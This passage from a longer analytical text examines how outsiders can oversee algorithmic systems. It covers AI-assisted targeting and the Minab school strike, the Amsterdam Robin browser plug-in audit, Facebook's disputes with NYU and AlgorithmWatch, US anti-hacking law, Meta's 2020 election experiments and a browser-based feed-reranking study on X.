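In this invented example, the number of wrongful strikes rises fivefold even though the software halves the error rate. The war on Iran so far does not support the possible defence that faster attacks save lives overall by shortening wars. According to O'Connor, the war was still going on nearly nine months after it began, although the American commander had reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

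Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up those errors. A more useful program might check every listed site for schools and clinics and block approval until someone had looked at a recent picture. This would slow attacks, which may be why commanders have not made it a priority. The claim that targeting software makes war more humane remains untested until they publish error rates from before and after its introduction.

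### Evidence from orbit and from leaks

Outsiders learned a good deal about the Minab school strike. Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images to suggest that the school was hit during a precision strike on the neighbouring base, possibly because of outdated targeting information. The Associated Press (2026) later reconstructed the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews.

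Satellite images can show what a missile hit and that a wall had stood there for years, but not what was on an officer's screen, whether Maven put the school there, how long anyone looked at it, or who pressed the button. Leaks fill some of these gaps, but leakers choose what to pass on, and the leaks about Minab in March and September pointed to different conclusions. The answers may be in logs that only the military holds. In June, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

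After the stock market crash of 2010, regulators could demand records of every trade from the exchange, and after the Tempe crash an independent agency examined Uber's data and published its findings, but in the Minab case the Pentagon is investigating itself. Investigators submitted findings in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official blamed the delay that followed on failures that went back years, according to KEYT. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

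Armies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knew how the software recognises a target could learn to fool it. That reason hardly justifies hiding the average time per review or the age of the photographs. It also does not rule out letting inspectors with security clearance read the logs and publish their conclusions.

After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that machine learning had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Without her statement, researchers could have documented his death but would have had little reason to connect it with an algorithm.

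### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This statement covers AI in general and sets no rule for weapons or for the review of targets. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

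Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Two years earlier, the American and Chinese governments had both stated in writing that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

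Even if both governments wrote down what Bessent described, "involved" would be a low standard. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is involved in the decision, and so was whoever approved the strike on Minab.

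## The Amsterdam browser plug-in that watched personalised media

A social media ranking program picks different posts for each user, and users see only their own feeds, so nobody can tell from one feed what the others contain. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* that society was losing sight of what such programs do. The group worked at the University of Amsterdam, mostly in law and communication science. To find out what people were seeing, they built a browser plug-in called Robin and asked a sample of Dutch people to install it.

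### The algorithmic control crisis

When most people got their news from newspapers and television, outsiders could easily monitor it. A regulator worried about election coverage could buy the papers and watch the evening news, and companies such as Nielsen measured the size of their audiences. A personalised feed leaves no public copy. Only the company that runs it has a full record of who saw what, and it has little reason to share it.

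Bodo and colleagues trace the problem to three developments. A few companies, such as Facebook and Google, came to dominate online communication. They let programs choose what to show each user. As personalisation spread, a growing part of what each person saw online became unique to that person. The group called the result an "algorithmic control crisis" and gave four causes:

1. Knowledge of what people see is fragmentary, and nobody can add up the separate feeds into a picture of society.
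2. There are no agreed benchmarks. If researchers found that news makes up 4% of the average feed, they would have no standard for judging whether that is too little.
3. There is little systematic research on the ethical side, such as when it is wrong to show people different things.
4. There is little research on whether existing laws and policies can control these programs.

Robin addressed only the first cause. In Chin and colleagues' terms for control, it was an attempt to repair sensing, because a parliament cannot correct what it cannot observe. The companies could observe a great deal, so the crisis mainly affected the public and its regulators.

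### Ways to audit an algorithm

An algorithm audit tests what a program does against a standard or a research question. For example, researchers might ask whether a social network shows car advertisements to men more often than to women. Bodo and colleagues describe several ways to investigate this, each of which misses something.

The researchers could read the program's code, but few companies allow this. Even Reddit, which is unusually open, keeps part of its code private to prevent abuse. The code might also reveal very little. For example, the program may have learned from past clicks that men open car advertisements more often, even if its code never mentions a user's sex. Someone who reads only the code will not find this pattern because it comes from the data.

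In a scraping audit, auditors send requests through a program's public interface and collect the responses. This can work for a price-comparison site that anyone can query, but many programs have no public interface or severely limit its use.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create artificial users. Two accounts could share an age, location and browsing history and differ only in sex, so any consistent difference in their advertisements would be due to sex. This is the best of these methods for isolating a cause. But an account with two weeks of invented browsing poorly represents a person with ten years of friends and purchases, so the difference might be larger, smaller or absent for real users.

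A crowdsourced audit records what real volunteers see. Researchers lose much of their experimental control, because the men and women in the sample will differ in many ways besides sex, including what they search for. They also need a large and varied group of volunteers, and they hold a lot of private data.

Finally, researchers can use ethnography, which means watching the people who build and run the program, or writing a program themselves and examining their own choices. They might learn that a sales team had asked for a male audience, which is hard to establish from the program's output, but they would not learn how many women had missed the advertisements.

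Bodo and colleagues used crowdsourcing, but they wanted to follow people instead of testing one program. Someone may notice a headline on Facebook, search for the story on Google and read it on a newspaper's website. An audit of Facebook alone would capture only the first step and could badly misjudge how much the feed matters to what that person knows.

### How Robin worked

When a participant opened a website on Robin's list, the plug-in sent the traffic through a proxy server, a computer that sits between the browser and the website. The proxy decrypted the traffic, copied it, encrypted it again and passed it on. Filters then removed passwords, bank details, private messages and data about people who had not agreed to take part from the copy. The rest went into encrypted storage run by SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. Traffic to websites not on the list went straight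 to its destination.

The copy showed what the participant's browser disclosed, for example through cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor. It also showed what the participant saw, such as news items, search results, prices and advertisements, and what they did next, such as liking a post or following a link. A criminal could use much the same set-up to steal passwords, in what security specialists call a man-in-the-middle attack. Here, however, participants had consented, and the filters were meant to discard passwords.

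Before adding a website to the list, a researcher had to fill in a form explaining which research question required it and what sensitive data it might contain. *News Won't Find Me?* (Merten, Metoui and colleagues, 2022), which later used the data, reports that the final list had 317 web domains. They included news sites, search engines, social media, health sites and shops.

The group planned to recruit 1,600 people from the LISS panel, a standing group of Dutch households that answers surveys for social scientists. Statistics Netherlands draws the households at random from the population register, so the panel represents the Dutch population much better than a group of students or online volunteers would. The researchers could also link each person's browsing to their survey answers about income, health or interest in politics.

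### What the researchers wanted and what the law allowed

European data protection law shaped most of the design. In 2017 the rules came from a 1995 directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in May 2018, just before the data collection ended. The law covers any information that someone could link to a person with reasonable effort, so replacing names with numbers does not exempt the data. If participant 482 reads the news of one small village and often visits a website about a rare illness, a neighbour could probably identify them. Browsing can also reveal political opinions and health problems, which the law gives extra protection, so the group needed each participant's explicit consent.

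The first conflict was over how much data to collect. To reconstruct a person's news diet, the researchers needed more data than any single company held about that person, but data minimisation forbids collecting more than the purpose requires. The list of permitted websites was their compromise. They justified including political parties' websites, for example, as a way to study whether parties tailored their pages to visitors and whether people visited party sites more often after they began reading mostly one-sided news. As a result of this compromise, Robin recorded nothing when a participant read political news on a site that was not on the list.

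Purpose limitation was another problem. Researchers must state a purpose before they collect personal data and then keep to it, but the group wanted Robin to serve several projects over several years, including some it hadn't yet thought of. They settled on "research into the effects of personalized communication". Even with a purpose that broad, adding a website halfway through might have required new consent from every participant. The GDPR is more flexible and lets people consent to an area of research, since scientists often cannot specify a purpose fully in advance.

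Open science requirements conflicted with privacy requirements. The Dutch universities' code of conduct required researchers to keep raw data for at least five years and make them available to other scientists with as little effort as possible. Data protection law required researchers to delete personal data they no longer needed and to limit who could see the data. Bodo and colleagues decided to delete the unprocessed data five years after the last publication. They also suggested that if a reviewer doubted a result, an ethics committee could show that reviewer only the data needed to check it. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the findings harder to test for critics who aren't reviewing for a journal.

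The hardest conflict was over consent. The law requires researchers to explain clearly what they will collect and why. CentERdata, which runs the panel, found the first consent form too long and complex, and the group rewrote it with a designer's help. About half of the people asked in a trial agreed to take part, and the rate was slightly lower in the real recruitment. The more clearly the form explained the monitoring, the more likely it was to put off people who care about privacy. Those people may also use the internet differently, for instance by blocking advertising cookies, so a clear form can bias the sample. It also reminds participants that someone is watching, when the researchers would prefer them to forget and behave normally.

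### Phones, trade secrets and terms of use

Robin worked only on desktop and laptop computers. Phones keep each app's data separate from other apps, partly to protect privacy, and offer little support for plug-ins. Bodo and colleagues called this their most important limitation, because people were spending a growing share of their online time on phones.

Several other laws were obstacles. A 2016 EU directive protects trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because a company keeps it secret. A ranking algorithm arguably qualifies, in which case its owner could forbid others to copy material from which they could deduce how it works. Bodo and colleagues noted that the directive exempts journalists but not academics. Depending on the website, database rights can also let the owner forbid copying of its contents, though that law has an exception for research.

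Websites also set their own terms of use. Twitter's were more permissive towards researchers than Facebook's, and it was unclear whether such terms bound researchers at all. Haim and Nienierza (2019), who built a similar plug-in in Germany, also called the collection of public information for research a grey area in *Computational observation*. A company can therefore discourage a study of its product without going to court, because a university may not want to take the risk. Facebook later used its terms against outside researchers.

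### Surveillance in order to study surveillance

Bodo and colleagues had to watch people in order to study how companies watch people and use the results to influence what those people see. They described this as an almost unresolvable paradox. Their data on a participant could be broader than Facebook's or Google's, because Robin tracked that person across different companies' sites.

The resemblance is limited to collecting data. The researchers explained what they were doing, let people pause the plug-in and did not use the data to sell anything or to change what anyone saw. The paradox also depends on the companies not sharing the records they already hold of what they show their users. Bodo and colleagues considered monitoring a sample of people only the second-best option. The EU has since created a right for approved researchers to obtain platform data. This would still intrude on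 privacy, but it could spare researchers from building a second surveillance system.

The list of websites was probably the strongest safeguard, because data that Robin never collected could not leak. The filters were weaker because the group had to write them separately for each website, and a small change to a site's layout could make a filter fail without warning. Bodo and colleagues admitted that they could not guarantee that all unwanted information would be removed. This mattered most for participants' Facebook friends, whose posts appeared in the feeds even though they had not consented.

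A privacy committee could veto the consent form, the types of website on the list and the rules for handling data. It had equal numbers of members from the university and CentERdata, plus one outsider, so the project's own partners dominated it. But CentERdata had a strong interest in being strict, because a scandal could have driven people out of a panel it had spent years building. It insisted on extra filters to remove home and e-mail addresses, which the researchers could legally have kept. An outside specialist who regularly tried to find private data in the stored files would have been a useful addition.

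All of this took staff time that research budgets rarely include. Bodo and colleagues thought the better long-term solution was a permanent national panel for online media, run by independent organisations, much as Nielsen measures television audiences. New projects would then not have to negotiate their own consent forms or build their own filters.

### From 1,600 people to 77

The group recruited fewer than half the people it had planned to, and many of those contributed little or no data. The largest losses were in the Facebook data, which *Vulnerability in a tracked society* (Bol, Strycharz and colleagues, 2020) used to study who saw which companies' posts.

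| Stage | People | Share of those who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 712 | 100% |
| Used the plug-in and answered the survey | 413 | 58% |
| Facebook feed matched to survey answers, over a year | 115 | 16% |
| Supplied Facebook data in January and February 2018 | 97 | 14% |
| Included in Bol and colleagues' statistical models | 77 | 11% |

Merten and colleagues describe the 712 as people contacted, probably because the survey went to those who had already agreed to the tracking. Reluctance explains only part of the losses they report. The Facebook analysis lost 178 of the 413 people who used the plug-in because they did not use Facebook on the computer that Robin was tracking. Many of them had accounts and may have used Facebook on their phones. This technical gap made the sample much smaller as well as less complete.

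### Who saw which companies' posts

Bol and colleagues collected 5,611 Facebook posts from the 97 people and found that 2,814 of them came from the pages of companies and other organisations. They sorted these posts by industry and, for each of 20 industries, tested whether eight characteristics predicted that a person had seen at least one post from that industry. The characteristics were age, gender, education, income, confidence in using the internet, trust in online companies and two measures of knowledge about online marketing and privacy rules.

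Men were more likely to have seen posts about cars and electronics, and women posts about health. Older people were more likely to have seen posts from health organisations and political parties, and younger people posts about beauty and fashion. People with less education saw more posts from the entertainment industry, and people who trusted online companies saw more about health. In a later test, people who rated their own health as poor were also more likely to have seen health posts. Bol and colleagues concluded that health companies were clearly targeting particular users, and warned that advertisers could exploit people's fears.

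The data do not support so firm a conclusion. Eight characteristics in 20 models make 160 tests. At the usual threshold, each test has a 5% chance of finding a pattern where none exists, so chance would produce about 160 × 0.05 = 8 findings. The full results, in the supplement to *Vulnerability in a Tracked Society*, contain exactly eight. Some of them may still be real, since we would expect car makers to target men, but the statistics cannot show which.

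The estimates are also very imprecise. The odds of having seen a car post were 9.55 times as high for men as for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.99 to 45.86. If 20% of women saw such a post, the best estimate for comparable men would be 70%, but anything from 33% to 92% would fit the data.

Small samples can also miss real differences. The 80 people with both Facebook data and survey answers included 52 women and 28 men. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is at least about 33 percentage points, such as 34% of women and 67% of men. With the planned 1,600 people, half of them women, 7 points would have been enough. Bol and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed real effects, but still took the lack of a link with people's knowledge as a sign that companies do not use it for targeting. A sample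 of 77 people is too small to establish that.

They concluded that women see posts about fashion and beauty while men see posts about cars and technology, but their models showed no significant difference between men and women for fashion and beauty.

Even with a larger sample, Robin's data would not have shown whether a post reached a person because a company paid for it, a friend shared it or the person followed the company's page. A woman with a chronic illness may see posts about health because an advertiser targeted her, or because she joined a patients' group years ago. The study therefore measured exposure to posts but could not identify who was responsible for their appearance in the feed.

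The study of 77 people does show that researchers can match real feeds to survey answers, and it suggests which differences deserve a proper test. A sock-puppet audit could follow up the result on cars by using accounts that differ only in sex.

### How much news people saw

Robin was more useful for simpler questions, for which the researchers could use more of the sample. In *News for you!*, Vermeer (2021) analysed about 1.2 million page visits by 354 people to find out how they reached the news. Of 8,276 browsing sessions, 56% began with a direct visit to a news website, 20% with a search engine and only 10% with social media. People mostly stayed with their favourite outlet and preferred entertainment news to politics.

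Merten and colleagues examined the Facebook feeds of 115 people and found that about 4% of the items named or linked to a news outlet. This is close to the 5% that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave in 2018, so in this case outsiders could check a company's statement. The true average may be lower, because the 115 appear to exclude 67 people whose feeds contained nothing from the listed news sites.

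The share of news was about 10% for people with the most interest in politics and under 3% for those with the least. This finding is more credible than most of the advertising findings, because Merten and colleagues had predicted it and it passed a stricter statistical threshold. It counts against the hope that social media would bring news to people who do not look for it. People who reached an article through social media went on to more news 22% of the time, compared with 41% for people who came from a news website.

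Merten and colleagues could not tell how far Facebook's program was responsible. A politically interested person may follow newspapers, click on more articles and have friends who share them, and each of these can bring more news into the feed. The program may only be amplifying a difference that already exists.

For news, the crisis looks less severe than Bodo and colleagues feared, at least for Dutch people at their computers in 2017 and 2018. Most of them still chose their news by going to an outlet's own website. People may rely more on feeds when they use their phones, which Robin could not observe. There is also still no benchmark for how much news a feed ought to contain.

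### Other plug-ins and data donation

Haim and Nienierza tried a less intrusive design. Their plug-in read what the browser displayed on Facebook rather than sending traffic through a proxy. It saved only public posts, which protected participants' friends. Participants could view their data and delete any of it, though none deleted anything.

Recruitment went much worse than in Amsterdam. The researchers e-mailed 800 members of a German panel who had volunteered for academic studies, and offered the last 300 a chance to win a €25 voucher. The first survey was completed by 104 people, of whom 23 installed the plug-in and 8 of those also completed the second survey. Among those who dropped out after the first survey, 26 used a browser that the plug-in did not support, 18 did not use Facebook, 3 used it only on a phone and 28 refused to install the plug-in.

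About half of the people asked in Amsterdam agreed to take part, while only about 3% of those invited in Germany installed the plug-in. This suggests that an established panel makes recruitment much easier. The German study's better privacy protection did not make up for the lack of a panel, perhaps because people have to trust the researchers before they read about the safeguards.

Larger samples are possible. *Non-News Websites Expose People to More Political Content Than News Websites* (2024) combines surveys of 7,266 people in three countries with records of more than 106 million website visits. If its main finding is right and people see most political content outside news sites, researchers who count only visits to the news outlets on Robin's list will miss much of it.

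Data donation doesn't require people to install anything. EU law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can pass to researchers. The file can cover what they did on their phones, which Robin could not record. It also describes past behaviour, so people cannot have acted differently because a researcher was watching. Donors can inspect the file and remove anything they want to keep private before they hand it over.

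Donating data still takes effort, since a person has to request the file, wait for it, download it and upload it again. People who care about privacy may refuse here too. Haim and Nienierza point out that these files usually lack context, such as the comments and number of likes shown beside a post. A file may list every article a person opened but omit the hundreds of posts they scrolled past, which a researcher needs to judge how the program ranked them. The company decides much of what the file contains, so researchers who rely on donated data still depend on the company they are studying.

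## Facebook and the researchers who audited it from outside

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues warned in *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, April 2019) that researchers who test a company's program without its consent may break its terms of service, and that the company may sue them. For example, a test can require fake user accounts, which many websites forbid. Rahwan and colleagues added that it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms could also be a crime in the United States, and that this uncertainty might discourage research. Two years later, Facebook shut one group of researchers out of its site, and another group closed its project because it feared a lawsuit.

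### Studying programs the way biologists study animals

Rahwan and colleagues wanted more such tests. Most of the people who study an algorithm also built it, and they usually measure how well it does its job, such as how accurately it recognises faces. Few of them are trained to run experiments on behaviour. Reading the code may not be enough to predict what a program will do once it interacts with real users and other programs. Rahwan and colleagues therefore proposed observing programs in their surroundings, as biologists observe animals, and changing those surroundings to see how their behaviour changes.

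They borrowed a framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who asked four kinds of question. They apply to a social media feed much as they do to a bird's song:

| Question | A bird's song | A social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What sets off the singing? | Which signals move a post up? |
| Development | How did the young bird learn it? | Which past clicks trained the program? |
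| Function | How does it help the bird survive and breed? | What does this ranking do for the company? |
| Evolution | Which ancestors sang something similar? | Which parts come from older programs? |

The question about function bears most directly on control. Rahwan and colleagues note that a site that does not maximise its users' engagement may lose out to one that does. Even if a company's engineers are free to change the feed on any given day, competition could push them back towards the old one.

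Rahwan and colleagues hold the people behind a machine responsible for any harm it causes, even when researchers study the machine as they would an animal. If a dog bites someone, they write, the owner is responsible, but knowing how dogs behave still helps to predict bites.

### The Ad Observatory at New York University

In 2017 people outside Facebook could see only the political advertisements that appeared in their own feeds. The American news organisation ProPublica built a browser plug-in that let volunteers share the advertisements they saw. The plug-in exposed political ads that were scams or came from untraceable sources, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). In 2019 Facebook blocked it from collecting information on how advertisers chose their audiences. Researchers at New York University (NYU) later took over the project, and by August 2021 their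 own plug-in, Ad Observer, had about 16,000 users.

By then Facebook had a public archive of political ads, the Ad Library, but it left out the targeting information. Researchers also couldn't tell from the archive alone which political ads were missing. Suppose volunteers see 1,000 political ads that advertisers did not declare as political, and 900 of them are in the archive. Facebook is then catching about 90%, roughly the rate that Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, reported. She called that pretty good, but said it still left hundreds of thousands of political ads out of the archive.

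In the summer of 2020, Facebook objected to the plug-in. In October it sent a formal letter giving the researchers 45 days to stop, and the two sides kept negotiating until the following July. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, set out the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the plug-in evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and data about people who had never installed it.

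Edelson replied that the names and pages in question belonged to advertisers, who must have a public page to advertise on Facebook. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the plug-in's code twice before recommending it. Mozilla reported in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that the plug-in collected ads and their targeting details but no personal posts or information about friends. On this evidence, the plug-in collected little or no private information.

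Facebook's remedy also did not stop the data collection that the company called a privacy violation, because the plug-in kept running. The researchers lost access to the Ad Library and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following public posts, because they could reach both only through their personal accounts. They had to close their public website, which had drawn most of its data from the Ad Library, and a tool they had built for groups that monitor misinformation.

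Clark had written that Facebook acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had imposed that order after earlier privacy failures. Two days later, Levine (2021) replied for the agency in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, telling Mark Zuckerberg that the order does not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped that the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then, Facebook had clarified that the plug-in broke the privacy terms the company had written in response to the order, not the order itself, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*.

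### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, studied Instagram, which Facebook owns. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a plug-in that copied their feeds to the group's database. The group compared what the volunteers saw with what the accounts they followed had posted. It concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people when their pictures contained no text. Facebook denied both findings and called the research flawed, but did not list the flaws.

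In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its terms forbid automated data collection. It also argued that the plug-in broke European data protection law, because the volunteers' feeds contained pictures by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were sharing only their own feeds, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. Prompt deletion reduces the harm, but Facebook's objection had some substance, because European law covers even data that is deleted moments after it is collected.

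According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat of legal action and closed the project on 13 July 2021 because it could not risk a court case against a trillion-dollar company. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Facebook denied threatening to sue. The group deleted its data, but its media partners kept anonymised copies. The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung later used the donated data to report that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

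### How strong was the privacy argument?

Facebook had good reason to be nervous about research apps. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz presented as a tool for psychologists. The app also gathered some information about their friends, and its maker passed data to a political consultancy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in the settlement that followed.

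Tromble (2021) presents the case for Facebook fairly in *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research*. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, had argued that any outside tool can leak data, however carefully it is designed and tested, and that the FTC's order made a leak much more costly for Facebook. Tromble accepts both points but replies that they apply to everyone who uses Facebook's data, including the businesses that could get approved access when academics could not. Facebook could have demanded regular independent audits of research tools, in which specialists would try to break into them.

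The privacy argument is stronger against AlgorithmWatch, whose plug-in copied posts by ordinary people, than against NYU, whose plug-in copied advertisements. Privacy cannot fully explain the NYU ban, because the ban left the disputed plug-in in place. Edelson suspected a commercial motive, because her group published information about an advertising market that Facebook dominates. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

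As an alternative, Facebook invited the NYU researchers to use its own targeting data for the 2020 election, which Clark described as more comprehensive than anything the plug-in could gather. The researchers declined. Facebook's data may well have covered far more ads than 16,000 volunteers could see, but the researchers could not have checked it for omissions.

### When breaking a website's terms is a crime

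In the United States, the main legal risk came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law dating from 1984. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Congress had in mind something like burglary, but if a website's terms forbid false names, a prosecutor could argue that anyone who signs up under one has no authorisation.

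Alan Mislove, who co-wrote *Machine behaviour*, had gone to court over this question in 2016. He and Christopher Wilson, a fellow computer scientist at Northeastern University, wanted to run a sock-puppet audit of job websites such as LinkedIn and Monster, using invented job seekers and jobs to check whether race, sex or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They planned to label each profile as fictitious to avoid misleading real employers. The plan still broke the websites' terms, and a senior Justice Department official testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not impossible.

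In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the planned research was not a crime. He wrote that a user accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password that shows the user is the person with the right to enter. Signing in with a password that a website issues to anyone who registers does not bypass such a gate. Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, seldom read and easily changed, so they give people too little warning to serve as criminal law, and that treating them as criminal law would let every website owner decide what counts as a crime.

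Bates found the researchers' plan legal, so he dismissed the case without granting the protection they had asked for or deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech covers such research. Other judges do not have to follow his ruling. Bates also left open what happens when a company writes to a researcher and withdraws permission. About seven months later, Facebook sent the NYU group a letter demanding that it stop collecting data.

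In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in a case about a police officer who had searched a police database he was allowed to use, but for a purpose his department forbade. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people do not break this law by looking up information they may access, even for a forbidden purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A person is either allowed into a given part of a computer or not, whatever their motive. The Court worried that a broader reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not settle how someone has to bypass a limit on access to break the law.

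In May 2022, the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy defines this as looking for security flaws, so a study of whether a hiring site favours men might not qualify. Under the same policy, though, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough for a charge, and neither is breaking a restriction in the terms of service. A later attorney general can change the policy more easily than Congress can change a law. The policy also does not affect lawsuits by companies (Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*).

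### The lawsuits that remain possible

X, formerly Twitter, has tested how far a company can go with contract law. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, automatically collected public posts from the site and criticised X for the hate speech it found. X sued, claiming that the group had broken its terms and cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in March 2024 and left little doubt that he thought X wanted to punish its critics. X's appeal shows that a small group can win at the first stage and still spend years in court. The appeal court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 but had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

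X also lost to Bright Data, a company that sells data collected from websites. The judge said X would have to show how the collection harmed it, even if it could prove a breach of its terms, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. That requirement ought to help academics, whose plug-ins rarely do a website any harm except to its reputation.

A court ruling on shopping software may also help the researchers. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent logs in to Amazon with a customer's account and shops there. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the customer, with the agent's help, was the one accessing Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the agent worked through the customer's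 computer, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

By the same reasoning, if a volunteer opened Facebook with a research plug-in installed, the volunteer, not the university, would be accessing the site. A plug-in that reads the page inside the volunteer's browser would be legally safer than one like Amsterdam's Robin, which sent the traffic through the researchers' server. But the ruling was preliminary and did not rule out claims for breach of contract.

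### Meta's 2020 election studies

Outside researchers are least likely to be sued if they work with the company. While Facebook was warning NYU about the university's plug-in in 2020, it was preparing a large study of the presidential election with outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of NYU. The academics took no payment from the company, registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over what they published. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, paid for the research, and its staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data.

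Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the ranking program in an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who agreed to take part. For three months around the election, Meta showed a random group of them the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Science, July 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both sites. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political opinions and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

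Other experiments in the project produced similar results. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues had Meta show people about a third fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. This did not measurably affect any of the eight kinds of attitude they had chosen in advance. When Meta removed reshared posts in another experiment, people saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions stayed about the same.

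These are strong experiments. Meta assigned people at random, so a difference between the groups must come from the feed or from chance. It also changed the real feed, including on phones, for samples far larger than Robin's 77. The results count heavily against the idea that turning off the ranking for a few months would calm American politics.

The study provides less evidence about the effects of years of ranking. Everyone in it had already used Facebook or Instagram, and the chronological feed drew on friends and pages they had chosen earlier, partly from the ranking program's suggestions. If the program had shaped their views by 2020, three months without it might have been too short to undo that.

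### A feed that changed during the experiment

Meta kept control of the feed throughout. After the election it introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, which changed the ranking for the comparison group too. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Science, 2024) that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

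Suppose that in every 100 posts, a chronological feed shows 6 unreliable ones, the everyday ranking shows 5, and the emergency ranking shows 4. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranking would show one fewer unreliable post per 100 in a normal month and two fewer during the emergency. Both measurements would be correct, but the second would make the everyday ranking look twice as protective as it is.

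Guess and colleagues defended their results but accepted that a different version of the program might have produced different ones. The criticism mainly affects their finding about untrustworthy sources. It matters less for their finding that opinions did not change, although a milder comparison feed could have hidden an effect there too.

Michael Wagner, an academic the project had appointed to observe it, called the arrangement "independence by permission". He considered the research trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. The outside academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, and it was hard to ask for data they did not know about. Meta could also decide whether there would be another study.

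### Reordering feeds in the browser

Researchers can also change a feed without asking the company. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and published the results in Science in November 2025, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their 1,256 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that intercepted the feed as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The plug-in moved posts with several kinds of this content up or down before displaying the feed.

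For ten days, some volunteers saw fewer hostile posts than usual and others saw more. Comparison groups used the plug-in without any change to the order of their posts. Volunteers then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made these ratings about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder, among both Democrats and Republicans.

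Someone who would have rated the other party at 20 would, on average, rate it at 22. That is a small change for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues compare it with about three years of change in the average American's feelings. This is a lot for ten days, though they did not show that it would last. Like Robin, the plug-in did not work on phones.

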